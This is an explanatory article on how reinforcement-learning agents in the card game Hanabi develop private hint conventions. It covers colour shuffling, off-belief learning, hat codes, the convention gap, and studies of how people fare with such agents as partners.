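The correct answers to this task are the same in every run, whatever conventions the agents use. An agent also has to make predictions from the start of training, before any conventions exist, when the literal content of hints is its best information. This gives it a reason to learn how that content relates to the cards, and separate runs can share the habit of relying on it.

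Agents trained with the auxiliary task can still learn private codes, though. Once "red" reliably means "play your newest card", a "red" hint helps the network predict that its newest card is playable. This may be why one of the 12 agents with the auxiliary task still scored close to zero when paired with the others.

Agents trained with both methods scored 22.07, and even the worst of them averaged about 20 with the others. The two methods plausibly complement each other, since colour shuffling discourages meanings attached to particular colours and the auxiliary task favours hints whose literal content is useful. But this group may have lacked an incompatible agent by chance. If each run had a one in twelve chance of producing one, 12 runs would produce none about 35% of the time.

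### Smaller networks and written descriptions

Network size also mattered. Among the colour-shuffled agents, the three with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues found that different strategies began to emerge in more complex networks, and cross-play scores fell. A simple network can represent fewer codes, so separate runs have fewer ways to differ. But a simple network did not help without colour shuffling. Plain SAD agents failed with every other agent, including those with the same simple network, presumably because even a simple network can learn different meanings for "red" in different runs. The comparison is also small, with only three agents for each version.

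In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) changed how the network represents the game in their agent, R3D2. The agents described so far receive the position as a long string of ones and zeros, and their networks have a separate output for each action. R3D2 instead receives a written description of the position and a short text for each possible action, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 about blue cards. A small language model processes the texts, and the network combines the results to estimate how good each action is.

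R3D2 learned by ordinary self-play, with no colour shuffling. Agents from three separate two-player training runs scored about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. An agent that had the written description but kept the usual separate outputs did better in cross-play than one with neither of R3D2's changes, but worse than R3D2, so both changes seem to contribute.

Sudhakar and colleagues think the text deals with symmetry implicitly, because two positions that differ only in their colours have nearly identical descriptions, so what the network learns about a red hint carries over to a green one. If so, training would be less likely to turn a small accidental preference for "red" into a private code, because strengthening the response to "red" would also strengthen the response to the other colours. Sudhakar and colleagues don't describe R3D2's hints, so its runs may share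 a convention like "any colour means play your newest card".

Another explanation is that all the R3D2 runs start from the same pretrained language model, so they initially have more in common than agents with entirely random weights. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a version with random language-model weights, but they compared how fast it learned, not how well its runs cooperated with each other.

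### A shared starting point

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, provide clearer evidence that the starting point matters. They started with an agent that off-belief learning had taught to play from literal content alone, then trained it further with ordinary Q-learning. Three runs averaged 23.96 in self-play and 23.77 in cross-play. With a second learning method, related to ACHA's, both scores were 24.25.

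This training did not penalise arbitrary codes. Such codes develop from whatever small preferences the agents start with, but every run here started with the same ones. The initial agent also already used hints to tell its partner about the hinted cards, so a new code could develop from that habit.

Hu and Sadigh then pushed the agents towards one convention or the other with written instructions. The colour version told the agent to play the specific cards whose colour its partner had just named, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint itself. The rank version swapped the two kinds of hint. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether each possible action fitted the instruction, given the partner's last move, and trained the agent to maximise:

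estimated score + λ × log(probability of the action according to the language model)

They turned GPT-3.5's "yes" and "no" answers into probabilities whose logarithm is exactly 1 higher for an approved action than for a rejected one. With λ at 0.15, approval was therefore worth 0.15 points. They halved λ at regular intervals, so by the end approval was worth less than 0.01 points.

That small, fading bonus was enough to make the instructed agents rely heavily on the kind of hint their instruction favoured. Their self-play scores stayed within about 0.2 points of the uninstructed agents', so a score of 23.8 or 23.9 doesn't indicate whether an agent communicates through colours or ranks.

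All the agents, instructed or not, concentrated on hinting and playing the newest card. At least 98% of the cards they played were ones they knew something about, either from hints or from counting cards. SAD's fifth-colour convention is different, because a hint that means "discard your oldest card" needn't touch that card.

A preference for colour or rank hints also mattered less among these agents. The uninstructed Q-learning agent, which uses both kinds of hint, scored 21.86 with the colour-based agent and 21.13 with the rank-based one, far above the 4.05 that Cui and colleagues' mismatched pairs scored. An agent that takes both kinds of hint as a reason to play a card can adjust to a partner that prefers one of them.

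### A partner that keeps changing

Self-play agents can fit their conventions closely to one partner because the two learn together. Cui and colleagues tested training agents in a chain instead. The first agent learns to play with a partner that acts at random, so it can rely only on the literal content of hints. The second learns to play with the first, and so on up to the fifth.

When Cui and colleagues trained these agents one after another, each became too specialised. The fifth agent scored 22.77 with the fourth agent from its own chain but 17.04 with fourth agents from other chains. They then trained all five at the same time, so that each agent's partner kept changing while it learned. The scores became 23.47 within a chain and 23.16 across chains.

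When a partner's habits change, its actions become weaker evidence about the hidden cards, as they would if it acted somewhat randomly. Cui and colleagues measured this by training a model to predict those cards. It did better with the finished version of the first agent (a cross entropy of 1.58) than with a mixture of versions from different stages of training (1.70). An agent with a changing partner can infer less from each action, so it has to rely more on the action's literal content. The entropy bonus discussed earlier has a similar effect, but there the randomness comes from the agent's own behaviour.

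Randomness added late in training seems to help SAD less. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained agents normally for 400 of 500 training periods, then replaced 20% of the partner's actions with random ones for the last 100. SAD's cross-play score rose from 14.12 to 14.70, well within the margin of error. The agents already had their conventions when the noise began, so it could make them more tolerant of unexpected actions but was unlikely to give separately trained agents the same conventions. The same method raised the score of agents trained by value decomposition more, from 7.70 to 11.38.

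### How incompatible are SAD agents?

Yu and colleagues' starting figure of 14.12 is surprisingly high, because Hu and colleagues' plain SAD agents scored only 2.52 with one another. Another SAD agent scored higher still, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed and 23.99 in self-play. Hu and colleagues chose this agent for a test with people, based on its cross-play score, from the agents published by the original SAD project.

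These figures measure slightly different things. The 2.52 comes from agents with four different networks, while Yu and colleagues' ten agents differed only by seed. The 20.99 comes from a single agent that the researchers chose because it cooperated well, and they don't say whether it was trained with the auxiliary task. Muglich and colleagues also warn that average cross-play scores vary greatly between groups of agents, depending on the batch size, the number of processors that simulate games, the network and the seeds. The 2.52 therefore can't be taken as the general cross-play score for SAD agents.

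Yu and colleagues' results for colour shuffling are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. In their experiments, shuffling lowered cross-play scores for SAD (14.12 to 11.35), independent Q-learning (13.55 to 11.93) and value decomposition (7.70 to 6.11). The differences are modest compared with the uncertainty, but all three are in the same direction. One possible cause is that shuffled colours give an agent more to learn, while every method had the same amount of training.

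A split between rank-based and colour-based agents could also produce such a result. If seven of ten colour-shuffled agents used ranks to mean "play" and three used colours, 53% of the mixed pairs would share a convention. If those pairs scored 22 and the others scored nothing, the average would be 11.7. Yu and colleagues don't report which conventions their agents used, so this is only an illustration of how much the average can depend on a few runs.

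They did find that how often two agents would choose the same action was a good predictor of the pair's success. They measured this in games between the two agents by checking, each time the second agent had to move, whether the first would have chosen the same action. Across pairings of SAD agents with all 30 agents in the study, the correlation between this agreement and the pair's score was 0.905. This is what one would expect if different conventions cause most of the failures.

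Even so, a fairly high cross-play score doesn't prove that two agents share conventions. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, in which each agent practised with the others in its population. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together. The researchers examined one agent from each population and found that the two used colour hints very differently and that both gave particular colours private meanings. Agents from different populations scored well together only because they seldom gave colour hints, and the researchers judged the agents hard for a person to play with.

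## Why do these conventions score so highly between copies of one agent?

Copies of one agent rarely misread each other, because the same network sends and interprets the signals. Private meanings therefore do little harm in self-play. They raise the score because a team can give only a limited number of hints, and each hint can convey more when both players agree on its meaning.

### The hint budget

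Bard and colleagues calculated that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a perfect game. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, prove that such a game lasts at most 71 turns, which fits: 25 plays, 17 discards and 29 hints. (Foerster and colleagues give a limit of 65 turns, which the proof shows is too low.)

Real teams will nearly always have fewer than 29 hints. To reach 71 turns, the players in the proof give eight hints and then play 22 cards in a row without a mistake or a discard. No real team could know enough about its cards after eight hints to do that. The players then use the four hint tokens from their completed colours, alternate discards and hints until the deck is almost empty, and play the last two cards on the last two turns.

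If each card needed two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank, 29 hints would cover only 14 of the 25 cards. Teams can do better than this because one hint can touch several cards, and players can act on cards they only partly know. Even so, a team that needs one hint to get each card played is far better off than a team that needs two.

A convention that saves a hint often saves a discard too, because every hint beyond those covered by the eight starting tokens and the tokens from completed colours requires a discard. Each discard might lose a card the team needs, and it uses up one of the 40 cards left in the deck after the deal.

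### How much can one hint say?

A player can name five colours and five ranks, but only those that the partner holds. Suppose Ben has five cards from a full deck. If n of the 50 cards have a certain colour or rank, the chance that he holds at least one of them is 1 − C(50 − n, 5) / C(50, 5), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cards from a. This gives:

| Hint | Copies in the deck | Chance that Ann can give it |
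|---|---|---|
| Any particular colour | 10 | 69% |
| "1" | 15 | 85% |
| "2", "3" or "4" (each) | 10 | 69% |
| "5" | 5 | 42% |

Adding up the chances that each of the ten hints is available gives Ann an average of 6.8 hints to choose from. Whatever meanings the players assign to the hints, Ben can learn an average of at most log₂(6.8), or just under 2.8, bits from her choice beyond the hint's literal content.

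Picking out one of five cards takes log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, so a hint can carry the message "play this card". Identifying a single card from a full deck takes about 4.6 bits, which is more than the choice of hint can supply. The hint's literal content may supply the rest, but only for the cards and properties it reveals. An efficient code will therefore tend to signal what to do with a card instead of what the card is. For example, the second ACHA agent's colour hints each select a card to play.

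Its code is far from the theoretical maximum, though, because its five colours carry only three different instructions.

### Why give two colours the same meaning?

BAD uses both "red" and "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", which makes that message available for 93% of fresh hands, compared with 69% if only one colour carried it. A third colour would raise the figure only to 99% and would no longer be free to carry another message, so two colours per message is a good compromise.

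The second ACHA agent uses a colour hint and a rank hint for this message, "red" and "5". Fourteen cards in the deck are red, a 5 or both, so at least one of the two hints is possible for 82% of fresh hands. The figure would be higher for two colours, because a hand is less likely to contain a 5 than a given colour.

This is a likely reason why learned codes contain synonyms, but it is inferred from the arithmetic, and the researchers do not give it themselves. The percentages also assume a full deck. Later in the game, the players have used more cards of some colours than others, so a hint that was usually possible may become rare.

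### Hat codes

Some hand-written programs take private meanings much further, using a trick from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hat while seeing everyone else's. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) gives a simple example for four players. Alice counts how many of the other players' leftmost cards are playable. She then gives any of them a colour hint if the number is even, or a rank hint if it is odd.

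Suppose Bob's leftmost card isn't playable but Carol's and Dan's are. Alice counts two, so she gives a colour hint, for instance by telling Dan that his two middle cards are red. Everyone now knows that the total is even:

- Bob sees two playable cards, Carol's and Dan's. That is already even, so his own card isn't playable.
- Carol sees only Dan's. Her own card must be playable to make the total even.
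- Dan sees only Carol's, so his card must be playable too.

Three players have learned from one hint token whether to play a card, although the hint was literally about two other cards in Dan's hand.

Cox, de Silva and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, use the same idea to give complete instructions to four partners. With five players, each holds four cards, so there are eight possible instructions (play or discard any one of the four), numbered 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out the best instruction for each partner, adds up the four numbers and takes the remainder after division by 8. The remainder determines which partner receives the hint and whether it is about rank or colour. All eight combinations are always possible, since every hand contains at least one colour and one rank.

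In their example, the instructions are 0, 4, 0 and 2, so the total is 6. The partner whose number is 4 sees the other three hands and works out that their numbers add up to 2. Subtracting 2 from 6 gives 4, which means "discard your first card". The other three do the same calculation to get their own instructions.

A more complicated version uses the number to narrow down a card's identity instead of recommending an action. In five-player simulations, it reached a perfect score over 75% of the time, only slightly worse than players who cheat by looking at their own cards and follow a simple rule of thumb.

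Jeff Wu's program WTFWThat extends this version to teams of two to five players. The next table sets the scores that Bard and colleagues report for it beside those of the best SAD agents, from Hu and Foerster:

| Players | WTFWThat, average | WTFWThat, perfect games | Best SAD agent, average | Best SAD agent, perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.45 | 0.28% | 24.01 | 52.39% |
| 3 | 24.20 | 49.1% | 23.93 | 48.05% |
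| 4 | 24.83 | 87.2% | 23.81 | 41.45% |
| 5 | 24.89 | 91.5% | 23.01 | 13.93% |

With four or five players, the hat code scores nearly perfectly and well above SAD. If the players also simulate possible continuations before each move, it averages 24.83 with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five, according to figures collected by Grooten and colleagues.

The code is weak with two players, which Hu and Foerster attribute to the smaller number of available actions. Wu's program always has at least three distinguishable signals for each partner, and often four. It can always give a colour hint that touches a particular card, a rank hint that touches it, or a hint that misses it. In a five-player game, that makes 12 to 16 signals, and all four partners can decode each one, so together they receive 14 to 16 bits from one token. In a two-player game, there are only three or four signals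 and one partner to read them, so a token conveys at most 2 bits. Adding up several hands doesn't help either, because the player giving the hint sees only one.

Larger teams have fewer hints: five players can give at most 22, by the same reasoning that gives 29 for two players. But when every hint informs four people, 22 hints give the team much more information than 29 hints that each inform one person.

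The hat code shows how much a team can gain when its hints don't have to be about the cards they touch. SAD did not learn anything as efficient. Hu and Foerster suggest this may be partly because SAD doesn't explicitly search through possible conventions. A hat code is also hard to discover gradually. Suppose each leftmost card in the four-player example has a 30% chance of being playable, independently of the others, and Alice already uses the code. If Bob doesn't know to consider Carol's and Dan's cards, a rank hint only raises the chance that his own card is playable from 30% to 37%. He has little reason to respond, so Alice gains little from using the code. The team gets the full benefit only when everyone does the calculation.

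### Measuring how much players rely on conventions

Two-player agents can't use this trick, but they can still get cards played without fully identifying them. *The Convention Gap* measures how far their plays go beyond literal content by subtracting the actual failure rate from the predicted one. The prediction takes account of every hint about the player's hand and every card the player can see. In the paper's example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red sequence has reached 1 and the blue sequence 3, so the card is playable if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player then counts the copies that could still be in that slot:

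| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the predicted failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays like this and ten failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

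The paper proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player relies only on what happened in the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The partner meets the last condition if, for example, it picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank. The result holds for both cautious and reckless players, because a reckless player has a high predicted failure rate and fails as often as predicted. In simulations of about two million plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

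So if the first two conditions hold, a gap that persists over many games shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. But those choices can also carry extra information without producing a gap, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed has a gap of exactly zero. Simulated games between simple rule-based programs had a gap of −0.6 points, largely because 82% of their plays were certain successes.

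Going by literal content alone, 31.4% of human pairs' plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.2 points. Literal content guaranteed the success of 42% of all plays, so those needed no convention. Among the rest, the gap was 45.2 points.

If people had instead played the card that looked safest from the literal content of the hints on the same turns, it would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose. At roughly 21 plays a game, that would lose more than three lives. The comparison is rough, because a team that always played the safest-looking card would give different hints and reach different positions. But it shows why players with good conventions can do better by making plays that look riskier.

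### What can a team score without conventions?

Off-belief learning offers a better comparison for measuring how many points conventions add to the score, because it can train agents that gain nothing from private meanings. A gap in percentage points doesn't measure this, and neither does the estimate that conventions account for about 40% of the information in BAD's games.

Suppose Ann has hinted "red", and Ben is considering playing his newest card, which the hint didn't touch. In ordinary self-play, he would learn from whether the actual card was playable. If Ann tended to say "red" when it was, he would learn to play it. *Off-Belief Learning* changes this step:

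1. A model first learns to predict a player's hidden cards from games in which everyone acts at random. Random hints reveal almost nothing beyond their literal content, so the model learns to use that content and to count cards.
2. When Ben chooses an action in training, the algorithm uses this model to deal him a substitute hand that fits what he has seen.
3. It applies his action to the substitute hand, lets Ann respond as she currently would, and estimates the value of the resulting position. Ben learns from this imagined outcome.

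The substitute for Ben's newest card is playable only as often as the hint's literal content predicts, whatever Ann intended. Playing it after "red" therefore earns no extra reward, so Ann has no reason to say "red" to get him to play it. She still learns to tell him useful facts, because she expects him to act on them later.

Giving ordinary agents the literal probabilities as an additional input wouldn't be enough. According to the paper, the agents would still develop conventions, and the probabilities would lose their original meaning.

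The first agent in the series is called level 1. Level 2 interprets past actions as if level 1 had taken them, so it can assume that its partner tends to share useful information. If the partner avoids an action that looks good, level 2 can infer that the partner probably sees a problem with it. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. The next table gives self-play scores from *Off-Belief Learning* for the first four levels and from Fukushima and Puphal for the fifth, alongside the failure rates and gaps from *The Convention Gap*:

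| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 | 20.92 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 | 23.41 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 | 23.93 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 | 24.16 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without relying on conventions. It already knows the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Its small gap is consistent with this, since a preference for hinting playable cards is enough to produce one.

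The difference between levels 1 and 5 suggests that conventions are worth about three points. The true figure could be somewhat smaller. In theory, level 1 learns the best way to play from literal content alone, but a trained network only approximates it, so perfect literal play might score a little more than 20.92.

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds 2.5 points, while going from level 2 to level 5 adds only another 0.75, even though the gap nearly doubles. Scores this close to 25 leave little room for improvement, and some deals make a perfect score impossible however well the team plays.

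Level 1 makes about 22.8 plays per game, of which 21.4 succeed, while level 5 makes 24.9, of which 24.3 succeed. The difference in successful plays accounts for nearly all of the three-point gap in score, so level 1 scores lower mainly because it gets fewer cards onto the table, not because it loses games by running out of lives. Hints are limited, and level 1 needs more literal information before it can play a card, so the extra hints and discards probably leave it fewer opportunities to complete the sequences.

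A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a high score. Human pairs have a larger gap than level 5, but average only 18.5 points under strict scoring. They may rely more heavily on conventions but make more mistakes elsewhere in the game.

### What happens when a convention is blocked?

Level 5 relies mainly on the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. Fukushima and Puphal found that 40% of its plays use a card its partner has just hinted by colour. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. These plays account for about three quarters of level 5's total gap between expected and actual failures. Level 1 makes such plays less than half as often, and they fail almost exactly as often as expected from literal content.

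Blocking these immediate plays lowered the average score only from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agent made many of them on a later turn instead. When the researchers stopped the agent from ever playing a card when hints had revealed only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points, to about 18.3.

That is lower than the score of level 1, which uses no conventions. The blocked agents still gave hints as if their partner could act on them, so they used tokens on messages that had no effect, whereas level 1 has learned to choose hints for their literal content. The drop of nearly six points therefore overstates how much conventions help a team that has time to learn another way to play. Fukushima and Puphal also regard such losses as upper limits for agents that could retrain.

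Smaller interventions show that the agent has several ways to convey the same message. The researchers divided its plays into narrower categories, blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap, and compared the effect with that of blocking the same number of plays at random. The largest category made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Only about 0.12 points of the loss could therefore be due to the convention itself, and that difference was within the margin of error.

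Blocking the eight categories one at a time lowered the score by amounts that add up to 0.77 points, while blocking them all together lowered it by 1.84. When one kind of play is blocked, the agent can often use the information in another way, but this is harder when the alternatives are blocked too. It is therefore hard to assign a value to any single convention, and one that appears in many successful plays may still be easy to replace.

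### How much do arbitrary colour meanings add?

These experiments compare more and less use of conventions, so they don't show whether an agent benefits from arbitrary ones, such as giving "red" a meaning that "green" doesn't have. Colour shuffling tests this more directly, and in the SAD results it lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 or 0.04 points.

An agent could send more messages by giving different colours different meanings, although the score doesn't depend on which colour gets which meaning. The near-equal scores suggest that colour-shuffled agents find other signals that work about as well. They can use ranks, and they can still convey information through which cards a colour hint touches.

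Colour shuffling leaves some arbitrary conventions in place, such as using any colour to mean "play your newest card". Off-belief learning is stricter, because each level must build its conventions on those of the level below, starting from literal content. In theory, each level has only one possible outcome, so separate training runs should learn the same conventions. The trained agents come close to this, averaging 24.10 at level 4 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs.

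*Off-Belief Learning* also trained colour-shuffled agents on the same network architecture, and these averaged 24.14 in self-play, a difference of only 0.04 points from level 4. An agent can therefore get nearly all the benefit of conventions by using ones that other training runs also learn, and it is hard to tell from its self-play score whether it has done so.

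## Why do people fail to understand these conventions?

Most tests of private conventions pair agents with other agents. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with two of their agents. Each person played one game with a SAD agent trained by ordinary self-play and one with an agent trained with colour shuffling and the auxiliary task, without being told anything about how either agent played.

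| Partner | Average score | Games that ended with all lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 9.15 ± 1.18 | 85% |
| Colour-shuffled agent | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 45% |

These are partial scores. Under strict scoring, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75, because it survived only three of its 20 games and the maximum score per game is 25. By the same calculation, the colour-shuffled agent could have averaged at most 13.75.

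Some decks are harder than others, so two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The colour-shuffled agent's team scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If neither agent were better, a result at least this favourable would have a probability of about 0.004.

The difference is therefore probably real, though 20 games per agent are too few to measure its size precisely. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of colour shuffling, because the two agents came from different training projects and the paper doesn't say whether the self-play agent had the auxiliary task.

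The self-play agent was the SAD agent mentioned earlier, which averaged 20.99 with agents from other training runs, so it was not unusually hard for other machines to play with. The agents must have learned similar enough conventions to cooperate, but the club members could not follow those conventions.

### What a person would misread

The scores don't show which conventions caused the trouble, and no experiment with people has separated the possible causes. The codes documented in other agents suggest several.

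**A hint can concern a card it doesn't touch.** Suppose Ben, a human, is playing with the second ACHA agent, which uses "5" to mean "play your newest card". If the agent tells him that his oldest card is a 5, he will probably keep the 5 and ignore his newest card, so the hint is wasted. It is worse if Ben says "5" to protect the agent's oldest card, because the agent plays its newest one and may lose a life, so Ben's sensible hints can lose the game.

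However, people also use indirect hints. Fukushima and Puphal found that people have a larger convention gap than off-belief agents mainly because of hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. None of the five levels of agent learned to use such hints. So Ben has difficulty because he doesn't know this particular rule.

**The agent's default may be the opposite of the person's.** *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives "discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest" as a typical human convention. BAD and the three Rainbow agents normally discard their newest card. A person playing with one of them would expect it to discard its oldest unidentified card. They might use a hint token to save an old card that is in no danger, while the agent discards a 5 it has just drawn.

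**Silence can carry a message.** In the earlier example, the lack of a warning reduced the chance that a player's new card was a 5 from 10% to 0.6%, because the partner would have warned about a 5 in 95% of cases. Now suppose the agent holds the card and its partner is a person. The person expects the agent to discard its oldest card, sees no hurry, and would warn about a new 5 only 20% of the time. If no warning comes, the chance that the card is a 5 is:

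(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8.2%

The agent still acts as if the chance were 0.6%. When the roles are reversed, the person does not notice the agent's reassurance, and nothing in the game reveals it.

**The same hint can mean different things.** BAD's hint about its partner's newest card may mean "play this" or "keep this". Human hints can also be ambiguous, but human players share rules for telling the meanings apart, such as checking whether the hint touches the oldest unhinted card. A person playing with BAD for the first time doesn't know which circumstances determine what its hint means.

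**Players can't discuss their hints during the game.** *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) notes that people commonly agree on conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards. The club members could do neither with their AI partners.

This last problem affects human pairs too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that expert players scored surprisingly low when they played with a diverse set of unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues, however, write that people can do very well without agreeing on a full set of conventions. Both can be true if strangers share enough habits to play reasonably well but not enough to play at their best.

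### Do people like the partners they score well with?

In their 2021 study, Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, the hand-written program, with the kind of agent that had done better with the club members, SAD with colour shuffling and the auxiliary task. They did not include a plain self-play agent. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

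The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it understood them better. Of eight questions that compared the partners directly, only the one about mental effort showed no preference. Some people found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

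The 19 self-described experts rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Scoring well with the learned agent evidently didn't make its moves seem reasonable. Three people reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

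In a larger study, people's ratings of learned agents varied. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited 241 people, each of whom played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, while the colour-shuffled agent and another learned agent, Any-Play, received low ones.

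Those two agents had the highest average scores in the pool when playing with agents trained or written by other methods, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the off-belief agents. But the off-belief agents scored higher with people. Excluding a program that moved at random, an agent's score with agents made by other methods had almost no correlation with its teamwork rating (0.05).

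The later study also describes the ratings of SmartBot and the colour-shuffled agent as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the clear preference in 2021. Participants' experience may explain part of the difference, since experts were the most critical in the first study and only 93 of the 241 people in the second rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7.

Participants in the 2025 study could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged the agent for playing a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. Such a move can be harmless if the team has lives to spare, and BAD may even use it as a signal, but it looks like a blunder to a person who doesn't know the signal.

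People gave slightly higher ratings to agents whose actions depended more on the state of the game (a correlation of 0.22), though the agents differed very little on this measure. This suggests that an agent can vary the meaning of its hints without putting people off, provided that they can see why.

In another experiment, reported in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games with another person, two with the rule-based program Piers and two with a Rainbow agent. That agent had learned by playing with Piers instead of with copies of itself, so its training favored conventions that Piers could follow. The experiment therefore doesn't test the Rainbow conventions described earlier.

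### Simulated human partners

Tests with people are slow and expensive, which is why they involve so few games. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces the people with networks called human proxies. Each network first learned to imitate the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved by playing with itself, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. The two-player proxies choose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, and the human move is among their four most likely choices 95% of the time.

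The proxies average 22.76 with copies of themselves. Other agents had these strict scores with them:

| Agent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to play with an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Colour shuffling | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |

The colour-shuffled agent's median score is far above its average, which indicates that most games went well but a large minority scored zero because all lives were lost. If the other games averaged 20 points, about 30% of its games ended this way.

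Off-belief learning does best, followed by colour shuffling and then self-play, which is the same order as in the results with people. Off-belief learning used no human games, so building up from the literal content of hints seems to produce conventions close to the ones people use.

The self-play agent here did much better than the agent whose strict average with the club members was at most 3.75. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agents were different and the proxies imitate players who know a large written system of conventions. The researchers also hadn't tested the proxies with real people, who might adapt to a strange partner in ways that the proxies don't.

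### Codes that people can't guess but might learn

Self-play conventions that nobody could guess may still be easy to learn, even though results like these suggest that they are illegible. In their 2021 paper, Siu and colleagues call behaviour legible if it expresses the player's intentions, and they write that the private conventions left over after colour shuffling are not legible to a person "without extensive observation". This leaves open the possibility that a person could learn them eventually.

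The second ACHA agent's colour code, for example, is hard to guess, though anyone can learn it from one sentence. A person who knew that one colour meant "play your newest card", two meant the second-newest and two the second-oldest would still have only a 1 in 30 chance of guessing which colours were which.

No newcomer would guess the H-Group's more arbitrary signals, but they can look them up. Canaan and colleagues note that players who coordinate explicitly can use any colour to signal that the card in any chosen slot is playable, which is the kind of code ACHA learned. People can also fail to guess a code that a person wrote. FireFlower follows conventions that a person wrote to resemble human play, but *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) lists it with SAD and Rainbow among the programs that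 score poorly with people.

A person could also learn a simple code by experiment. Since the same network gives and receives hints, its response to a "red" hint shows what the hint means when the agent gives it. Ben could hint "red", see the agent play its newest card, and then play his own newest card when the agent hinted "red" to him. But the club members had only one game to work this out, and each experiment uses a hint token and may lose a life. The third mistake ends the game. Ben learns more slowly from the agent's hints to him, because he doesn't see his own cards until they leave his hand.

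Other conventions would be hard to use even with a written guide. David Wu decoded much of BAD's play from finished games, but a person playing with it would have to track all its inferences from memory. Kantack and colleagues doubt whether people could carry out the obscure conventions of self-play agents even if they understood them.

Hu and Sadigh suggest that people cooperate better with a strategy they can summarise concisely in words. They illustrate this with a game in which five balls are each worth +1 or −1 point. Alice sees the values and names a number from 1 to 5. Bob is blindfolded and either takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back with a value of −1.

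The obvious strategy is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary training runs found strategies that scored just as well, but Bob's response to Alice's last two numbers followed no obvious pattern. To play with such an agent, a person would have to memorise a table of 25 entries instead of a one-sentence rule.

### Can people be taught?

Kantack and colleagues tried to turn the difference between a person's play and a program's into advice. Their Hanabi agent considers twelve factors that human players had named as important, such as whether an action plays a playable card or discards one that isn't the last useful copy. It calculates the value of each action as follows:

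value = sum over all factors of (weight of the factor × expected effect of the action on it)

An agent's weights describe its strategy. To instruct a player, the method looks for the smallest change to those weights that would make the agent choose as the player does. It then reverses that change and presents the largest parts as advice, such as "value discarding a safe card more". The researchers prefer this to listing the agent's weights because people may not know their own weights. The researchers' initial weights for human play needed large changes before they predicted real human decisions well.

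However, they tested the advice on a program, not on people. They took a copy of their agent, greatly exaggerated its preference for discarding, and instructed it to play more like a person. After 40 rounds of advice, it agreed with 68% of 376 decisions made by one of the researchers. This shows that the advice can move a strategy in the intended direction, but it doesn't show that people can follow it.

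The method also couldn't teach most of the conventions described here. None of the twelve factors refers to a particular colour or to a card's position, so no change in the weights could express "red means play your newest card".

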